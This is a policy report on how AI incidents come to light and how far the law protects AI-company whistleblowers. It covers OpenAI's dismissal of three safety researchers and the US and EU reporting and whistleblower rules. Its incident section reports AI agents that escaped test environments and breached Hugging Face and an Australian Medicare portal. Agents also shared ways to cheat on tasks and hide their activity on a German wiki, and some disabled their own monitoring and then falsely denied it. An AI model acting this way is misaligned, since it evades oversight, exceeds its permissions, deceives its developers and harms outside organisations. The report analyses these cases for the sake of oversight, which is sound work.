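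The events that led OpenAI to fire three safety researchers seem to have started on 1 September, when *The Information* described a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. Security staff called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The company found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with him.

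**OpenAI's account.** The company said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It said that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October it said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

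OpenAI had good reason to take leaks seriously. A frontier model's design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room used by company executives.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

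Wang said the company's reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026), Wang also said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

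All three denied leaking to *The Information*. In their four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, published on 8 October, they urged the company to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI denied any such plan.

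Nobody outside the company has seen evidence of a specific violation. The most important missing fact is what the messages to Greenblatt said. People turn on disappearing messages to hide leaks, but many also do it for routine privacy, so the setting alone proves little. It also isn't clear whether the chats were part of authorised work. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach, so some of its staff had to talk to people at Redwood, but it has not said publicly what those staff were allowed to share. METR declined to comment for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and the three did not respond to NPR's requests for interviews.

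Koch, Turner and Scorah, who work to support AI whistleblowers, argued that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Their argument assumes that the promise covered whatever the three employees shared, which OpenAI disputes. It is harder to answer their broader point that, under voluntary self-policing, a company decides what evaluators see and also judges whether its employees have shown them too much.

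The dismissals could harm oversight even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Evaluators learn a lot from the employees who answer their questions, and Homewood and colleagues expected some of those employees to tell a reviewer things they had not told senior management. Those employees now know that a person in Korbak's role was dismissed, by his account over how he did the job. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what a contact may share, with whom and through which channel. It could also let an outsider whom both sides trust read the evidence. That review might not settle the motive, as it did not in Ernest Fitzgerald's case, particularly if OpenAI put as little in writing as Korbak says.

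**The response in Congress.** Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply or to agree to any of these requests.

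### Grades and conditions

The table shows a grade for each outcome and which of the three conditions drawn from the historical cases it met. Beiermeister's dismissal has no grade because there is no sign that she took her objection outside the company.

| Disclosure | New fact | Body able to demand records | Decision the company needed | Change in statute | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Terms of the contracts | SEC, result unknown | No | No | B |
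| "Right to Warn" letter and Bing tests, 2024 | Tests without safety approval | No | No | Not directly | D |
| Aschenbrenner's memo and the 2023 hack | Hack kept from the FBI | No | No | No | D |
| Letter to attorneys general, 2025 | Little or none | Yes | Yes | No | B |
| "Pacing" letter, July 2026 | Number of worried staff | No | No | No | D so far |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Private fears of senior staff | No | No | No | D, perhaps B |
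| Warnings about test monitoring, 2026 | Executives' response | No | No | No | D, perhaps B |
| October 2026 dismissals | How OpenAI investigated its staff | No | No | No | D so far |

The two possible Bs depend on OpenAI's pause and its new monitors. The pause began four days before the *New York Times* reported the employees' warnings, so the article can't have caused it. If OpenAI would have made both changes because of the incidents anyway, both grades are D. The "Right to Warn" letter might eventually deserve a higher grade than D, because it strengthened the case for the whistleblower laws legislators have since proposed.

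Employees gave most of their new information to reporters, including accounts of the Bing tests, the 2023 hack and the ignored warnings. None of these accounts is known to have reached a body that then used a power to demand records. The attorneys general had that power, and OpenAI needed their consent, but the former employees who wrote to them offered an argument and little new information. Their letter still led to binding conditions. This fits the historical cases, where the body that received a disclosure mattered more than whether the insider had documents.

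The exit agreements are the exception, since OpenAI backed down within a week although no regulator had acted. The clause threatened the savings of OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI was competing with other developers to keep them. Few safety problems will give employees such a direct personal reason to object. The change is also only company policy, which OpenAI could rewrite, just as it could end the pause on its most capable models.

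## How AI incidents came to light and what regulators are still not told

Disclosures by AI company employees are useful to a regulator only if they contain facts missing from the reports that companies must already send it. California and the European Union now require such reports, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027.

### What overseers receive

The table shows the main arrangements in December 2026. The entries for the laws follow a summary by METR.

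| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | At or before release | The public |
| California, SB 53 | Internal use of models | Summary of catastrophic risk every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
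| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Yearly outside audit | 30 days after the company receives it | The same two bodies and the public, in redacted form |
| EU Code of Practice | Putting a model on the EU market | Before it goes on sale | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |
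| Voluntary government testing | The developer agrees to it | None | The testing institute |
| White House accord | Six companies signed it | Outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | An independent committee |

The main state duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its framework. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

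California law defines four kinds of "critical" incident: death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A risk is "catastrophic" if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that breaks out of its test environment but hurts nobody.

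The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and the duties cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta has not signed and must show compliance by other means. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

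Government testing of AI models is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and the equivalent US centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. No law sets a date for these tests or stops a company from withholding a model from testing.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. According to Lau and colleagues, its signatories promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies must have their teams and auditors in place by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know what to check the controls against.

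### Five incidents in 2026

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about seven weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw test agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. The responders took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the vendor. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

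OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped them and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. It did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, after a new alert led its staff to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) mentions Hugging Face, the software vendor and OpenAI's safety committee, but no regulator.

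A shorter reporting deadline would have helped only if it had applied to the early warnings. The table shows when a report would have been due if each warning had counted as a reportable incident.

| Warning | Due after 15 days | Due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seen messaging and going online, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Network alert, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Software store compromised, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

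Under California's reporting deadline, only a report on the May sighting would have arrived before 11 July. But probably none of the three warnings met California's definition of a reportable incident, since nobody was hurt.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity when they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Since May, the agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they did. The site's moderator had started deleting pages in June, and the agents had responded by making backups. The researchers traced the activity to OpenAI through the agents' usernames, server logs and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees.

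Reuters published the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said some of the company's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into its agents' behaviour, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it did not belong in that report.

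On 7 September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released after a senator's request.

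OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email the Australian government until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach happened. The email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody read it until the next day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

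In the meantime, Sam Altman had met the acting prime minister, who said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The agency's slow handling added days to the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had also got into or probed US government websites without authorisation. Lau and colleagues list this among several disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that month.

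On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This resembles the hypothetical engineer's result, except that the company published it. California counts deceiving a developer to get around its controls as a critical incident. The state exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

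### Who brought the incidents to light

| Incident | Who knew first | First disclosure outside | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff saw early signs | Hugging Face, 16 July | Victim |
| German website | Moderator saw the edits by June, OpenAI knew weeks before publication | Researchers, 4 September | Outside investigators |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, 10 September | Company |
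| US government websites | OpenAI | OpenAI, September | Company |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI, 20 October | Company |

The company brought three of the five incidents to light, a victim one and outside researchers one. Insiders brought none.

The count probably overstates how much OpenAI would have found without prompting. It discovered the Medicare breach during a review of old training and test runs that it began because of the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents, the Australian government might still not know about the breach.

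Insiders supplied facts that nobody else could. The researchers could establish what the agents had done on the German site, but only people inside OpenAI could tell Reuters that officials already knew. The company's technical report covers the missed alerts in detail, but only two employees' account showed that executives had months earlier rejected warnings about monitoring.

Five incidents at one company are a small sample that excludes undisclosed incidents. Anthropic has also reported that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in early September it disclosed a further incident from a cybersecurity test.

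### The case that voluntary disclosure is improving

OpenAI can point to faster and fuller disclosure of its incidents. It kept the 2023 hack quiet for more than a year, but in 2026 it announced its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection. Five weeks later it published a 38-page report with embarrassing details such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. It also said that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms of their assessment as well as the findings. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No outsider was in a position to see some of these, such as the weakened monitoring.

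Other developers have become more open too. Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents.

Companies also have sound reasons not to publish immediately, because early findings are often wrong and describing a software weakness before the vendor has fixed it helps attackers. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a full account once its investigation was complete. But a company can warn a victim privately long before it publishes, and OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

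In October the EU AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Koch and co-authors cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. They also quote Altman's reply to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

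As with NASA's aviation reports, a rising number of disclosures is hard to interpret. It could mean that companies are more candid, that they are searching harder or that their agents are misbehaving more often. Disclosure may also become legally riskier. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and each incident the company publishes could help the state's case. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less.

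### Eight information gaps

The reporting rules, the five incidents and earlier disclosures point to eight things that a regulator may need to know but has no reliable way to learn.

1. **What unreleased models can do.** The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Reports that are due at release would not have covered it. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, pointed out that Europe's rules may not apply to this one. The AI Office may still have a way in, because GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells, also took part. California's main source on such models is the quarterly summary.

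2. **Test results left out of reports.** Companies write their own risk summaries and choose what goes in. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company carried out and published the assessments it promised, but not whether its models are safe. None of the five incidents shows a company hiding a test result from a regulator, so this gap is an inference from the rules.

3. **Near misses below the reporting threshold.** The sightings in late May and the alert on 27 June were the best chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Even the EU's broader threshold is uncertain. The Commission said OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which noted that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

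4. **Departures from a published framework.** A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine, but in 2026 no state requires anyone independent to check. Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Until then, a regulator would probably learn of a departure from the company, from an insider or after something had gone wrong. The unapproved Bing tests came to light through a former employee.

5. **Security lapses.** OpenAI told the vendor about the compromised software store within a day, but the public learned of it only in August. California's definition covers stolen model weights only when someone is killed or injured as a result. The EU Code is stricter, since it requires a report on weight theft within five days.

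6. **When the company found out.** California's 15 days run from discovery, and the company knows that date better than anyone. In the German case, outsiders learned that OpenAI had known for weeks only because two people told Reuters. In the Medicare case, the date of 12 August emerged from documents released to parliament. Had a 15-day limit applied from then, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks.

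7. **Pressure on safety staff.** No required report asks whether employees objected to a decision or what managers told them. The EU Code commits its signatories to let staff challenge risk decisions, but a company could describe an excellent policy while its executives ignored warnings. The rejected warnings about monitoring, the alleged resistance to a wider inquiry and the disputed dismissals of October 2026 all concern this gap.

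8. **What evaluators may see and ask.** US developers must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but need not publish their instructions to them. The EU Code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. Illinois lets companies make auditors read documents on site, limit copying and sign confidentiality agreements. These are reasonable protections for trade secrets, but a regulator who reads the finished audit may not know what the auditor asked for and did not get.

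Some incidents also stay hidden from regulators because nobody at the company has noticed them, so no insider can disclose them. The Medicare breach seems to have gone unnoticed at OpenAI for almost eight weeks. Finding such incidents requires better monitoring and someone to search old logs.

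## What the law protects for employees of AI developers

Employees often know facts a developer's reports leave out, such as a dropped test result or a rejected warning. In the United States, no general federal law stops a private company from firing someone for giving those facts to the government. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, describes a patchwork of state laws, court decisions, and federal laws for particular industries such as railways and food. An employee's protection therefore depends largely on the state she works in, which for most staff at frontier developers is California.

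### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, added Section 1107.1, which protects a smaller group of people at AI developers.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Every employee | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
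| What they may report | A breach of any law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The state attorney general or "a federal authority" |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| What the company may not use to block reports | Rules and policies | Rules, policies and contracts |

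Both sections also protect reports to a supervisor and to certain colleagues who can investigate. Section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees even if reporting problems is part of their job. SB 53 does not repeat this wording, although the people it covers are those whose job is to report risks. A company might therefore argue that a safety tester who reported a risk was only doing her job and had not made a protected disclosure.

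SB 53's main advance is that it protects warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken, but the danger must be very large. As in the incident rules, a "catastrophic risk" must foreseeably involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

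LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found several problems with this definition. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count under the second heading, however much damage it does. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not count either. It is also unclear which employees are "responsible" for the risk. The term could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide which reading applies, and an employee would have to guess before reporting anything.

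An employee may not know whether California's SB 53 applies to her employer. The law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the state's computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only companies publicly known to qualify.

SB 53 still helps employees outside the safety teams, because Section 1102.5 protects them when they report breaches of it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. At the time, it was doubtful whether the law would have protected an employee who told the government. California has since banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, so an employee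 could report a lie on either subject as a breach of the law.

### Remedies in California

An employee who sues has to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, the same test that Congress gave federal employees in 1989. Under SB 53, a judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order.

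Civil penalties for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's reporting rules. The threat of damages and a court order probably matters more to a company with over $500 million in revenue.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. An employee can use the channel with only a good-faith belief, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI pointed out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. The act also does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

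It is less clear what the state would do with a report. LawAI noted that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the developers' own risk summaries, but SB 53 does not list it as a recipient of employees' warnings. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports their office has reviewed, which could show potential whistleblowers whether anyone acts on such reports.

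### The late changes to SB 53

Earlier drafts also protected contractors and board members. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed the group to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The changes listed in an analysis for the California Legislature include removing contractors and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A California Assembly committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

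Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told Winshell that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, answered that protecting too many people would encourage some to use the law unfairly and would put trade secrets at risk. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the protection for warnings about lawful practices "a very bold new step". Winshell replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect such warnings.

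The law covers "foreseeable" risks, so an employee can report one before any harm occurs. Winshell therefore goes too far in writing that it mostly protects reports made after someone has been hurt. The incident definitions that require an injury help determine who is protected, but they do not limit warnings to past injuries. The threshold also changed in employees' favour from an earlier draft, which had set it at more than 100 people.

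The loss of protection for contractors is harder to defend, because developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and find weaknesses. The act therefore leaves some of the people most likely to discover a danger unprotected.

### New York, Illinois and the danger standard

New York's frontier AI law relies on the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees, according to Winshell. That law covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that it also covers contractors, and that a danger of significant harm to one person is enough. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies and some other cases. The Illinois whistleblower law uses almost the same standard but requires only a good-faith belief.

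The phrase comes from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. In explaining it, the Senate committee that worked on the act said the law would protect a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an environmental official who complains that their agency does too little for the environment.

Courts have mostly followed that distinction. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents there had increased. The Interior Department fired her. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the board hearing her case had used the wrong test for her warnings, and told it to consider how likely, how imminent and how severe the harm was. The board ruled against her again, the court overturned that decision in 2010, and the board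 reinstated her in 2011.

In 1999 the same court had ruled against a prison psychologist who complained about arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. It found the danger too speculative because harm would occur only if several other things went wrong. A company's lawyers could make the same argument about many AI risks. These decisions concern federal employees and do not bind state courts, but they suggest that an employee should describe a particular model, test and consequence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that courts have never required a catastrophe under this standard, which makes it much easier to meet than California's.

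### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they may report inside the company or directly to an authority. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally respond within three months. If the employer punishes the person who reported, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. No contract can waive these rights.

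The Directive can even protect someone who goes to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. No American law or proposal for AI employees protects going to the press.

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the protection became enforceable in August 2026 for AI Act reports by employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. Most frontier researchers work in the United States, so they would not benefit. Since November 2025, insiders anywhere have been able to send reports to the European AI Office through an online tool, but the tool does not give American employees any rights against their employers.

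The EU's Code of Practice partly fills that gap. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against anyone who works for them and tells the authorities about a systemic risk from their models. The promise is not limited to people in Europe or to breaches of the law. But the companies make this promise to the European Commission, and a dismissed engineer in San Francisco probably could not sue over it.

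### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would create the first federal protection written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and contractors, and it protects three kinds of report:

- a breach of federal law related to AI;
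- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain advanced AI technology.

An insider could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a superior, and would need only a reasonable belief in what she reported. Contracts could not waive the protection, and employers could not force disputes into private arbitration first. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

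The U.S. Senate bill gives employees up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the labour department under a procedure borrowed from aviation law. That procedure allows only 90 days for a complaint, so an employee who took four months to find a lawyer might never be able to sue.

The bill also does not mention equity. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. They thought courts would probably let an employee recover lost equity, but wanted the law to guarantee it. They also proposed letting foreign employees, who may lose their visas along with their jobs, stay in the country temporarily.

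In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the idea's best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the bill in November. Any proposal it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, lapses and needs a new sponsor.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a broader proposal to regulate frontier AI nationally, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, again with double back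 pay. The summary does not mention reports of dangers that break no law.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI development. According to ArcaMax, Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards. If the final text matched the summary, employees in California could lose SB 53's protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. Employees in New York and Illinois would probably keep theirs, because it comes from general employment law, which the draft leaves in place.

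In July the sponsors introduced part of this framework as the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face breach, one of them wanted to add provisions on containing models. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### One escape under each law

Suppose an unreleased model gets out of its test environment and onto the rest of its developer's network, where staff shut it down. Nobody is hurt and no law is broken. An engineer thinks the company has not fixed the underlying weakness. She reports this to a government body that the relevant law recognises, and the company fires her. Each row of the table assumes that she works where that row's law applies and that the federal proposals have passed.

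| Law or proposal | Protected? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, Section 1102.5 | No | She reported no breach of the law |
| California, SB 53 | Perhaps | Her role, and whether the model could plausibly cause a catastrophe |
| New York | Probably | Whether the danger is specific, and whether she told the company first |
| Illinois | Probably | Whether she believed in good faith that the danger was specific |
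| EU Directive | Probably not | The AI Act may not cover a model still in research |
| EU Code of Practice | Promised | Whether the Commission holds the company to it |
| S. 1792 and the defence amendment | Probably | Whether she reasonably thought the company's response inadequate |
| Great American AI Act, as summarised | No | She reported no breach of federal AI law |

Under SB 53, the escape counts as a model evading its developer's control, but she must also have reasonable cause to believe that a model like this could cause 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That belief would be plausible for a model that can break into widely used software, but much less plausible for a small experimental one. S. 1792 would give her a second argument, because a weakness that lets a model escape might also let somebody steal it.

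The company's own promises could change the answer in California. If it promised in its published framework to isolate such models and investigate every escape, and did neither, it would have broken SB 53, and Section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the violation. A more detailed framework therefore gives employees more violations to report, which unfortunately gives a cautious company a reason to write a vague one.

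She would also lose most of these protections if she told the wrong recipient. None of the American laws or proposals in the table protects her for telling a newspaper or a third-party evaluator. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. These laws would probably not have protected that conversation even if he could prove that he had been passing on a safety concern, because METR is not a government agency or a superior.

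Trade secret law creates another risk. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Because the engineer doesn't suspect a violation, handing over the logs that prove the escape might expose her to a lawsuit, though she could describe it in general terms.

### What companies promise their employees

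Few developers have published enough of their whistleblowing policies to compare them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full policy.

Anthropic made narrower commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules. The 2024 and 2025 versions let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, with reports about that executive going to the board. Anthropic also promised in them that no non-disparagement agreement would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement existed, both of which OpenAI's exit agreements had restricted. Google's published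 code of conduct bans retaliation, but it covers the whole company and is not specific to AI safety.

Ganz and Koch recommended that the board run the internal channel independently of executives and company lawyers, but California does not require this. A published policy is weak evidence of how a company behaves. For example, OpenAI had the most complete public policy in 2025, and a year later it was in a dispute over whether it had dismissed three safety employees for talking to outsiders.

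### Objections to stronger protection

The most common objection is about trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and claim that whatever she brought with her was whistleblowing. LawAI raised this problem and warned that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help attackers. Both are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, as California's law and S. 1792 do. California also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but an agency would still have to keep them secure. Congress could also extend the 2016 immunity to dangers reported in confidence, so that employees could hand over the evidence a regulator needs.

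Ganz and Koch advised against protecting disclosures to the public in the United States, saying it would be unprecedented. There is some precedent, since Teresa Chambers and Robert MacLean both went to reporters and won their cases. But they were federal employees, and neither had disclosed how to build anything dangerous.

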